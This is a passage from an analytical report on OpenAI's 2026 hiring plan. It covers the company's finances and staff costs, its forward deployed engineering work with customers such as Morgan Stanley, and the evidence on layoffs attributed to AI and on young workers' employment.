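Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, which for OpenAI mostly means running its models to answer users. Zitron thought the research payments to Microsoft were most likely for training new models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gave a similar interpretation. Neither had a breakdown, so some of the $17.2 billion may have paid for things other than computing. The Microsoft column also leaves out the computing OpenAI buys from other companies. Still, $17 billion is adequate as a rough measure of the computing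 bill.

The best measure of OpenAI's 2025 loss here is its operating loss, since hiring more people adds to it directly. It was $20.92 billion, which is revenue minus the costs in the table. The net loss attributable to the company was $38.53 billion, after a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' interests when OpenAI became a for-profit business. TechSpot wrote that the loss would be nearer $8 billion without that charge, but it is hard to see how. In Zitron's figures, the loss is $60.35 billion before part of it is assigned to other owners, and subtracting the charge leaves $18.8 billion.

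The published figures spread staff pay across all four categories and don't list it separately, but they do put an upper limit on it. After the payments to Microsoft, $16.8 billion was left for everything else, including employees, advertising, offices and other suppliers. That comes to $4.2 million for each of about 4,000 people, and the average cost of an employee must have been well below that.

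### Pay and stock awards

OpenAI pays its employees mostly in stock. The Wall Street Journal put the average stock award at $1.5 million per employee for 2025, based on financial data that investors had seen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Stock awards equalled 46.2% of annual revenue, compared with 32.6% at the data company Palantir, the next highest on The Decoder's list. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a post on an employee-ownership blog, put OpenAI's average award at 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year they went public, without adjusting for inflation.

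These numbers fit the accounts, since 46.2% of $13.07 billion is $6.04 billion, almost exactly 4,000 times $1.5 million. This supports the total, though the Journal may have worked out one number from the other. *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, put stock compensation at $2.5 billion, apparently for the first half of 2025. Staff numbers rose all year, so about $6 billion for the full year is plausible. *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, also listed stock payments among the company's largest expenses for that half-year.

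Cash pay is harder to estimate. The Israeli business site CTech reported that the stock comes on top of high base salaries and substantial bonuses. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses of up to several million dollars each, but those bonuses are a poor guide to what a new salesperson earns.

The best evidence on cash comes from Britain, where companies must file accounts. Ingham reported that OpenAI's UK arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, which is £2.3 million per person. That included £87.3 million in wages and salaries, or about £794,000 per person, and £168 million in share awards, or about £1.5 million per person. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, each employee cost roughly $1 million in cash and $2 million in stock.

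The British awards were about a third higher than the company-wide average. Part of the difference may come from how staff were counted. The UK figure uses the average number of staff over the year, while 4,000 is probably close to a year-end count, which makes the cost per person look lower in a fast-growing company. The UK arm does research as well as sales, and with only 110 people, a handful of very large awards would raise the average. OpenAI is unlikely to pay this much everywhere, because at $3 million each, 4,000 people would have cost $12 billion in 2025, leaving less than $5 billion for all other expenses outside Microsoft.

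### What 3,500 more people would cost

Any estimate needs some guesses, and the following ones matter most:

1. The cost covers only the 3,500 additional people. Someone who replaces a leaver takes over pay that OpenAI was already spending.
2. In the middle case, each new employee gets the 2025 average of $1.5 million a year in stock and costs $500,000 in cash, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The cash figure is a guess, because no company-wide average is public.
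3. The low case assumes $500,000 in stock and $300,000 in cash, since many of the new people would be in sales and would not get a star researcher's award. The high case uses the British figures, rounded.
4. People arrive at a steady rate between 21 March and 31 December, so on average each works 39% of a year in 2026.
5. Recruiters' fees, rent and the computing that new employees use are left out.

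| Case | Cash per person | Stock per person | Full-year cost of 3,500 people | Cash part | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.3m | $0.5m | $2.8bn | $1.1bn | $1.1bn |
| Middle | $0.5m | $1.5m | $7.0bn | $1.8bn | $2.7bn |
| High | $1.0m | $2.0m | $10.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.1bn |

The true figure is probably between the low and middle cases, at $3 billion to $7 billion for a full year. The $1.5 million average includes the most expensive AI researchers in the world, and they can't make up most of the thousands of people the company plans to add in nine months. This estimate could be too low, mainly because competition for staff may have pushed awards higher in 2026.

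The $7 billion is about a fifth of OpenAI's total spending in 2025, more than half of its revenue that year and more than its whole sales and marketing budget. In cash, however, the middle case costs only about $1.8 billion a year, a tenth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft. Research and development spending rose by $11.4 billion between 2024 and 2025, more than six times that annual cash cost.

Shareholders would bear most of the rest through dilution, but the dilution would be small. In the middle case, the new employees' stock would come to $5.25 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion.

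Cost of revenue took 57 cents of every dollar OpenAI earned in 2025, leaving 43 cents for everything else. At that rate, OpenAI would need about $4 billion in additional sales to cover the new staff's $1.8 billion in cash pay, and about $16 billion to cover their full $7 billion cost, which includes stock. Its revenue grew by $9.4 billion in 2025. OpenAI could readily afford the salaries, but the stock makes it much harder for the new staff to pay for themselves. Covering these costs at 2025 margins is a demanding test, because cheaper computing would reduce the sales needed and researchers' work may take years to bring in money.

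Computing is still the largest expense over the longer run. Ingham cited projections that OpenAI would burn almost $280 billion by 2030. Four years of cash pay for the 3,500 additional staff, at the middle rate, would be about $7 billion, or 2.5% of that amount.

The plan's low cash cost depends on employees continuing to value their stock, which they cannot sell freely while OpenAI remains private. The company filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, but in September Altman said it would not do so that year, citing concerns about AI safety. Critics suspected that its finances were also a reason. By October OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make existing awards worth considerably more on paper. If employees grew tired of waiting for a listing, OpenAI would have to raise salaries or find buyers for their shares, and the cash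 cost of 3,500 more people would move closer to the full cost.

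## The work of technical ambassadors inside customer companies

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was recruiting specialists in "technical ambassadorship", but OpenAI does not appear to use that phrase as a job title. On its developer site, OpenAI uses "ambassador" for members of the public who organise local events about Codex, and it supports them with credits, food and prizes for attendees. The paid staff who do the work the newspaper described are mainly called forward deployed engineers (FDEs), AI deployment engineers, applied AI engineers and AI deployment managers.

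OpenAI's careers page listed 814 openings in November 2026. At least 80 were in Technical Success, a department that helps customers after they have bought something, and at least 32 were in Forward Deployed Engineering, together about one in seven. This gives a rough idea of how much of the hiring was for technical ambassadors, but one advertisement can lead to several hires, and the mix may have been different in March.

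### The jobs and their pay

A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation to build and run a system there. According to OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for the London office, the engineer does everything from finding out what the customer needs to writing the code and launching the system, and travels up to half the time. Ojstersek's *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (2026) describes a project in Japan to move a company's old software to newer technology. An engineer there might spend one day asking the payments team what must not go wrong, the next turning the answers into tests, and another writing the migration code. According to OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, a deployment lead runs the schedule and deals with the customer's managers.

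The other jobs involve less building on site. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer* describes an adviser who helps a portfolio of existing customers choose uses for AI, designs systems and builds prototypes. In *Applied AI Engineer, Digital Natives*, the customers are technology companies such as Stripe, Uber and Reddit, which build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI had probably renamed its AI deployment engineers "applied AI engineers" by November. *Applied AI Engineer, Enterprise* calls the team "AI Deployment Engineering", and the careers page that month had about 30 openings for applied AI engineers and none for a plain "AI Deployment Engineer".

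AI deployment managers mostly teach. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Manager* job advertisement lists workshops, hackathons and executive briefings, and the managers succeed if the customer's staff keep using the products. A "Builder" version of the advertisement covers training for software developers.

| Job | Main duty | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Forward deployed engineer (legal work) | Builds and launches systems inside customers' organisations | $162,000–$280,000 |
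| Technical deployment lead | Runs forward deployed projects | $198,000–$335,000 |
| AI deployment engineer | Advises a portfolio of customers and builds prototypes | $197,000–$278,000 |
| Applied AI engineer (technology companies) | Helps customers put OpenAI's models into their products | $251,000–$278,000 |
| AI deployment manager | Trains customers' staff | $162,000–$230,000 |
| AI deployment manager, "Builder" | Trains customers' developers | $197,000–$278,000 |

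The forward deployed figure comes from OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Legal-SF*, and other specialities may pay differently. All six jobs also come with stock. The earlier estimate of what 3,500 new staff would cost assumed about $300,000 a year in cash per employee in its low case and $500,000 in its middle case. Given these salaries, the low case is more realistic for this kind of employee.

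The newspaper describes technical ambassadors as people who help businesses make better use of OpenAI's tools. That description fits a trainer at least as well as an engineer who spends months writing code at a bank, so "technical ambassador" is best read as a loose name for all of these jobs.

### Why trials stall

A trial usually shows that a model can do a task on chosen examples, but in production employees rely on the system every day, using live data, and its mistakes have consequences. When OpenAI launched its Frontier platform in February 2026, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said most companies still had no simple way to put AI agents to work inside the business, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

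The company's data is often the first obstacle. Customer records may sit in one system, contracts in another and the rules for interpreting both in an employee's head. ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with forward deployed team leader Colin Jarvis, reports that his engineers spend most of their time on this problem. They write the layer that translates raw data into the terms the business uses, so that the model can, for example, combine a database with a folder of documents when needed.

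An agent with access to everything could show one client's file to another client's adviser, so someone has to decide what it may read and change, and keep a record of what it did. OpenAI wants its deployment leads to settle this at the start of a project, because a security team can block the launch if it first hears of the agent just beforehand.

Language models are harder to test than ordinary software, which normally gives the same output for the same input. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and a wrong answer may be as well written as a right one. Customers therefore need "evals", sets of realistic cases that experts have answered or graded, and customers rerun them whenever the system changes.

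Even an accurate system fails if employees keep working as before. Jarvis told interviewer Md Nur in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI* that the usual result is "a cool demo but no adoption". He said users won't trust output they can't verify. He also thought many companies pursued too many small uses of AI, and so rebuilt the same data connections, tests and controls for each one.

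According to OpenAI (2026), "What's slowing them down isn't model intelligence". OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells models, and its own engineers' experience doesn't entirely support the claim. Ojstersek reports that on the Japanese project, the model kept making simple mistakes and the engineers asked OpenAI's researchers for more training data on translating COBOL, an old programming language, into Java. But OpenAI also learned that good models and remote advice were not enough. BestHub's *Why OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineering Takes Six Months to Deliver Usable AI* quotes Jarvis as saying that the earlier hands-off support was "just not reliably getting these folks to production".

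### Morgan Stanley's assistant, from scoping to handover

The best-documented deployment is at the US bank Morgan Stanley, which built an assistant on GPT-4 to answer its financial advisers' questions. The work took place in 2023, before OpenAI had a forward deployed team, but ZenML says it set many of the patterns that the team later followed. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI and the bank, which both had reason to present the project as a success.

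**Scoping.** OpenAI's job descriptions start with choosing a first use that matters to the customer and agreeing how to measure success. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* lists three aims the bank had: finding information faster, automating repetitive work such as summarising research, and giving advisers insights suited to each client. Fortune (2023) reported that advisers went on to ask the assistant about the outlook for interest rates, how to open a retirement account and how to help a client prepare for marriage.

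The assistant finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is now routine, but in early 2023 the team had to work out much of it from scratch to build the prototype. According to ZenML, it took six to eight weeks to get the core working.

Advisers and prompt engineers graded the answers for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to revise its instructions to the model. The bank's staff also worked with OpenAI to find out how better search could make the answers more accurate. They reran a fixed set of sample questions every day, since a change that improves one answer can make another worse. The bank said the assistant went from handling 7,000 questions to answering almost anything from a collection of 100,000 documents.

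The number of advisers testing the assistant grew from 300 of the bank's 16,000 in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), to 1,000 by the end of testing, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. ZenML gives two figures for the length of the pilot, four months and six months. The press reports support the longer one, because the bank was already testing the assistant on 14 March and launched it on 18 September. Either way, winning the advisers' trust took two to four times as long as building the core system.

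One of Morgan Stanley's first questions was whether OpenAI would train the public ChatGPT on the bank's information. OpenAI agreed to retain none of the bank's data. InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley's Open AI-powered solution for advisors has expanded* (2024) reports that adoption had reached 98% by June 2024, and ZenML reports that advisers' use of research reports tripled.

The 98% figure could overstate use among individual advisers because it counts teams, and one enthusiast may be enough for a team to qualify. Neither company has published how much use counts as active. Still, it would be hard to reach 98% with a tool that advisers found useless. Jarvis was still giving that as the current figure in 2026.

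Jarvis told Ojstersek that a forward deployed engineer should ideally become unnecessary. If the customer needs the engineer back for the same problem, the first solution was probably incomplete. His team hands finished systems to the customer's own engineers or to a partner firm rather than running them for years. Morgan Stanley learned the method as well as receiving a product. It went on to launch Debrief, which turns recordings of client meetings into notes and draft follow-up messages, and tested it in the same way. It also began adapting the assistant for its institutional securities business.

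### From Palantir to OpenAI

The forward deployed engineer role comes from Palantir, a US data-analysis company founded in 2003 whose early customers included intelligence agencies. The agencies' data was secret and scattered across incompatible systems, so Palantir sent engineers to work beside the analysts. The engineers adapted the software on the spot and told colleagues at headquarters what to add to the main product. Interview Query's *Why OpenAI Is Hiring Forward-Deployed AI Engineers Like Palantir*, a post on a careers site, argued that OpenAI had reached the same conclusion as Palantir, that complex systems need difficult integration work to succeed, not just demonstrations.

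OpenAI did this kind of work in 2023 for Morgan Stanley and for Klarna, a Swedish payments company. It then focused on consumers for much of 2024, and Jarvis said the people working with businesses felt overlooked, according to ZenML. Managers approved a dedicated team after the company turned back to business customers late that year. The team had two engineers at the start of 2025 and 52 by the end of the year. Ojstersek puts the team at about 140 in August 2026.

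That is fast growth from a small base, but the 88 people added in 2026 equal 2.5% of the 3,500 OpenAI planned to add. TechSpot reported that technical ambassadors would make up a significant share of the new staff. For that to happen, most of them had to be in the Technical Success jobs or in the separate company that OpenAI formed in May for deployment work.

### Frontier and its consulting partners

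OpenAI announced Frontier on 5 February 2026, six weeks before the Financial Times report. Companies use it to build, run and supervise AI agents. An agent on Frontier might handle a customer's complaint by looking up the account, checking the company's policy and filing the correction, and pass the case to a person only if necessary. The platform has four main parts:

- **Business context** connects data warehouses, customer records and internal applications, so that every agent works from the same information.
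- **An execution environment** lets agents open files, run code and use other software, on the customer's computers or OpenAI's.
- **Evaluation tools** show managers which agents are doing well and help to improve the others.
- **Identity and permissions** give each agent its own account, with limits on what it can see and do.

Frontier also accepts agents that the customer or another supplier has built. OpenAI limited access at launch, and the first customers included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber.

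These parts closely match the technical reasons trials stall. But a platform cannot decide which employee should check an agent's work, or persuade that employee to trust it. OpenAI therefore paired Frontier's customers with forward deployed engineers, and on 23 February it brought in four consulting firms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini both advise on strategy and connect Frontier to the customer's systems. Each firm agreed to a multi-year partnership and is training a group of staff whom OpenAI will certify.

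Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that the consultants bring knowledge of particular industries that OpenAI doesn't have in-house. They also bring far more people than a team of 140. OpenAI has hired staff to support them and advertised one such job in *Partner Applied AI Engineer*.

But the consultants' loyalties are divided. Quinn noted on the news site Digit that all four firms had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Kahn adds that they earn money installing software from Salesforce, Workday, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which Frontier could displace. A consultant whose client already prefers Claude has little reason to argue for OpenAI, so the alliance helps OpenAI serve more customers but doesn't give it exclusive access to them.

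### Adoption and lessons for products

Supporters of forward deployed engineering argue that customers adopt AI faster with engineers on site, and that OpenAI builds better products from what those engineers learn. Morgan Stanley's experience is good evidence for the claim about adoption, though nobody knows how the bank would have done without help.

ZenML describes a second case, a European semiconductor firm whose engineers spent 70% to 80% of their time fixing bugs and keeping designs compatible. OpenAI's team recorded the roughly 20 steps an expert takes to trace a fault and used them to test an agent based on Codex. At first the agent only investigated bugs and wrote up its findings for a person. Once the engineers trusted it, the team let it propose repairs, and then gave it a place to run its own code. The divisions that used it became 20% to 30% more efficient, and the eventual target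 was 50%.

These results are worthwhile but much smaller than those OpenAI advertises. Jarvis told Md Nur about a chip designer, possibly the same company, where the time for one complex workflow fell from six weeks to a day. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because a single task is only part of a division's work. The gain across the division is the better guide for a customer deciding what to pay.

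The evidence on products is stronger, since some of the results are public. At Klarna, the team had to expand a customer-service system from 20 policies to more than 400, too many to write instructions for by hand. It did this by building a reusable template with tests for each type of request. OpenAI released the method as free software called Swarm, partly because few people at the company were interested. The approach then worked at T-Mobile, on a project that ZenML describes as ten times more complex, and OpenAI developed it into its Agents SDK, a toolkit any developer can use.

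A newer example is a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms, launched in September 2026. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose the product's main features with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that experts were needed to tell a good demonstration from output that a bank could use. Because the team involved was Turley's, the example is better evidence for working closely with customers than for using forward deployed engineers in particular. OpenAI was also slow, releasing its product 14 months after Anthropic released one for financial analysis.

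### Labour, scale and margins

The main objection is that each new customer needs more people. Software companies are profitable because they write a program once and sell it many times, but an engineer can work at only one customer's site at a time. OpenAI tells new forward deployed engineers to expect to spend about half their time at customers' sites, and in Japan and the United Arab Emirates the figure is around 80%, according to Ojstersek. Good candidates are also scarce. Jarvis told Md Nur that the job requires technical depth, product judgement and an ability to win over sceptical users, which people usually develop in separate careers.

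If each deployment takes four engineers six months, roughly as long as Morgan Stanley's took, a team of 140 could complete about 70 a year. OpenAI says it has more than a million business customers. The figure of four engineers is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave almost all of those customers without an engineer.

The remedy is to reuse work. Jarvis aims for about 20% of a first project to be reusable and for the share to reach 50% after two or three more, at which point OpenAI's larger business teams can take over. In late 2025, he said most of these efforts were still near the beginning. OpenAI's *Manager, Applied AI Engineering (Enterprise)* also lists creating reusable designs among the manager's duties, along with distinguishing needs that many customers share from one-off requests. But Jarvis called generalising too early his team's biggest mistake, because attempts to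 find customers for a ready-made feature mostly failed.

OpenAI has not published the profit margin on this work, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the sales needed to break even. At its 2025 margin of 43 cents on the dollar, an engineer who costs $300,000 a year in cash must bring in about $700,000 of extra sales. Adding $500,000 in stock raises that to about $1.9 million, or $260 million for a team of 140. This is around 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026, and ZenML reports that the team looks for projects worth tens of millions of dollars or more to the customer. The current team could therefore plausibly pay for itself. Hiring thousands of such engineers would be much riskier, because the later ones would probably work on less valuable projects.

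Jarvis worries that the work could become profitable enough to distract the company. He has seen consulting firms try to become product companies and fail because they couldn't give up the fees. OpenAI treats its engineers as an investment in future products and lets them refuse well-paid projects that would teach the company little. For the same reason, Jarvis told Ojstersek that he wanted to keep the internal team fairly small and leave most of the expansion to the separate deployment company.

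Consulting firms can supply much of the remaining labour without adding to OpenAI's payroll. But the person who sees where the model fails will then often be a consultant, who may also be working with Anthropic.

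## Hiring while other companies cut jobs and blamed AI

In March 2026, when the Financial Times reported OpenAI's hiring plan, American employers blamed more job cuts on AI than on any other cause. Futurism wrote that the plan, if confirmed, could be a "striking counterpoint" to the story that companies no longer need human staff. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) drew the contrast more cautiously, noting that other companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, often citing AI.

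An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer gives AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

### The 2026 totals

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
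| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. The April figures come from CME Group (2026), which also published the May figures. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals for November and the year, and 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report, gives the AI figures. The August to October row equals the year's totals minus the November totals and the totals through July. Employers attributed another 37,303 cuts to AI in January, February, June and July.

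The 2026 total for job cuts blamed on AI was about twice that of the three previous years combined, but total layoffs did not rise with it. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when the federal government was making huge staff cuts. 2024 is a fairer comparison. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) counted 397,755 cuts in the first five months of 2026, about 12,000 more than the 385,859 in the same months of 2024.

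Employers blamed AI for about 17,000 job cuts in all of 2023 and 2024, and for more than 75,000 between March and May 2026. AI-attributed cuts therefore rose by at least 58,000 between the two five-month periods, and cuts for all other stated reasons must have fallen by at least 46,000. The other causes may have happened to ease as AI's effect grew. Employers may also have blamed AI for some cuts that they would have explained differently in 2024.

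### Block and other companies

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, attributed its job cuts to AI more bluntly than most companies did. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* that the company was laying off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote to shareholders on 26 February that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". Block was profitable, and its gross profit for the last quarter of 2025 was up 24% on a year earlier. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on 27 February.

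Critics replied that Block had simply hired too many people. Dorsey partly agreed, saying that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, and that the company corrected this mistake in mid-2024, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* (2026). Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

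*Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told critics to "look at the data". Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the staff grew to around 13,000. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

The $2 million is not evidence that AI replaced anyone. Block expected gross profit to grow 18% in 2026, and dividing 18% more profit among 40% fewer people nearly doubles the figure per person, whatever the reason for the cut. The rise to $750,000 is also weak evidence, because Block's in-house AI agent, Goose, had been in use for about 18 months by March 2026, so it was in use for only the last few months of 2024.

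Ahuja's better evidence is a 40% rise in productivity per engineer since September 2025. She also said a risk model that once took a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time. If everyone at Block, not just the engineers, had become 40% more productive, then with 18% more work to do, the company would need 84% of its former staff (1.18 ÷ 1.4). That would justify a cut of 16%, but Block cut about 40%. AI probably explains part of the layoff, and the rest must come from gains that Block expected but had not yet made, or from ordinary cost cutting.

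Other companies meant different things when they mentioned AI:

- Amazon laid off 16,000 people in January. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, attributed this to reducing costs as the company spent more on AI, DL News reported.
- Snap announced in April that it would lay off about 1,000 people, or 16% of its staff, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI.
- Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, using automation.

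Olsavsky's explanation is about budgets, so Amazon could have cut those jobs even if AI could do none of the work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, similarly said of April's figures that AI was replacing the money for individual jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves.

### How Challenger counts, and why a stated reason is weak evidence

According to CME Group (2026), Challenger counts layoffs when companies announce them, using state labour departments' data on mass layoffs. It then sorts them by the reason companies give, but doesn't investigate whether that reason is true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

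A company usually has several reasons to cut jobs and some choice about which one to announce. Admitting to falling sales or an earlier hiring mistake would reflect badly on its managers, whereas citing AI makes them look modern. Block's shares rose by a fifth overnight after it blamed job cuts on AI. Given such rewards, an employer could be expected to mention AI whenever it was even part of the reason.

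The count also includes both immediate cuts and cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and it probably supplied most of November's AI total. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, the most since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. Insurers added 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. One insurer, Allstate, was cutting staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quoted Challenger as saying that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies".

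A few announcements can therefore change the monthly count sharply. Employers attributed fewer than 1,320 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November, but AI's ability to do people's jobs did not improve that much in a month. The year's total is more informative than any single month, though it has the same faults.

Challenger's count can also be too low, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoff to announce. The employment studies suggest that most of the damage to young workers has happened this way.

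### "AI washing"

Critics call it "AI washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Altman, the best-known person to make the charge, said at a summit in India in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He said he did not know how common this was, but that AI was also displacing some people and he expected the effect to become "palpable" over the next few years.

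Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, thought companies were using AI to explain away weak revenue and margins. She thought the real causes were cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs companies were cutting. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

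Altman, Andreessen and Huang all make money from AI and would rather the public did not associate it with unemployment. Altman's position serves that interest least, because he also predicted real displacement. Gimbel and Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, have no such stake. Magrini told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers was simply not visible in the data.

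Executives' answers outside layoff announcements support the sceptics. Rogelberg describes a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. Nearly 90% said AI had had no effect on employment at their companies in the three years since ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI-attributed layoffs were unusual among employers. It is consistent with Challenger's count, because a few large companies can announce most of the cuts.

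Companies such as Block reply that AI has already changed how much work a small team can do, and that waiting for national statistics to confirm it would mean acting too late. This argument is reasonable for some firms. To identify them, Magrini suggests asking what problem a company wants AI to solve and how it will measure success. Block could name at least one task, the risk model, but a company that can name none is probably just cutting costs.

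### Studies of employment in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They compared workers in occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software engineering and customer service, with workers in less exposed ones. They also controlled for shocks to each employer, so that job cuts across a struggling company would not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

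Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping someone do it. Pay hardly changed.

The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and found that the gap had widened to 19%. This figure is relative to the employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If that had risen from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have gone from 100 to about 89, and if it had stayed at 100, the exposed group would have fallen to 81. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, while the number leaving increased little.

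The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allowed for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap was also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused it, and they found no evidence of economy-wide job losses.

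In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found little harm to much the same age group. They used the government's Current Population Survey to examine unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June to August 2026, because new graduates look for work in summer and their unemployment rate is then nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

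Their main method, difference-in-differences, measures how graduates' unemployment changed from the previous four years to 2026, then subtracts the change over the same period for a comparison group. This removes the effect of any general slowdown that hurt everyone equally. They tried two comparison groups, older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant relative increase in graduates' unemployment with either. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but that broader measure didn't rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

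Both papers can be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop would be missing from the Stanford researchers' exposed occupations, but Fairlie and Wu would count that graduate as employed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison could also miss an effect that built up gradually, because 2025 is one of their base years and the Stanford team had already found a gap that year. However, the Stanford result weakened when the researchers accounted for education, so some of their gap may reflect a difference between graduates and other workers that has little to do with AI.

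French data show a similar pattern to the American payroll records. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Gimbel's centre found no significant change through March 2026 in how quickly the mix of American occupations was shifting, or in how long people in exposed jobs stayed unemployed.

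AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter certain jobs, though the size of the effect is uncertain. There is little sign that AI has reduced total employment.

### Whether OpenAI's plan refutes the replacement story

OpenAI's plan to add 3,500 staff is good evidence against the claim that, by early 2026, AI could run a software company with very few people. OpenAI was the company most likely to manage without the extra staff, because it had its own models at cost, its engineers knew how to use them, and its chief executive had just argued for slower hiring.

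The more common claim is that AI reduces demand for some kinds of workers at some companies. OpenAI's plan is weak evidence against that claim.

A firm can hire while each employee produces more, provided its work grows faster than output per person. Suppose AI doubles output per person at both Block and OpenAI. If Block's work grew by 18%, in line with its forecast for gross profit, it would need 41% fewer people. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025. If its work grew as much in 2026, it would need 77% more people.

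Block actually cut about 40% of its staff, and OpenAI planned to increase its staff by 78%. The close match is partly luck, since revenue is a crude measure of work and nobody has shown that productivity doubled at either company. Still, the same improvement in technology could easily make one firm shrink and the other expand.

In the Stanford data, young workers' employment fell in jobs where AI could do the task itself. In jobs where AI mainly helps people, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Many of OpenAI's planned jobs look more like the second kind. A forward deployed engineer, for example, has to win over a sceptical security team, which someone straight out of university would struggle to do. Ahuja told Estrada that Block, which was cutting 40% of its staff, still expected to hire in sales and AI-focused engineering, so it was looking for some of the same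 people as OpenAI, which planned to grow by 78%.

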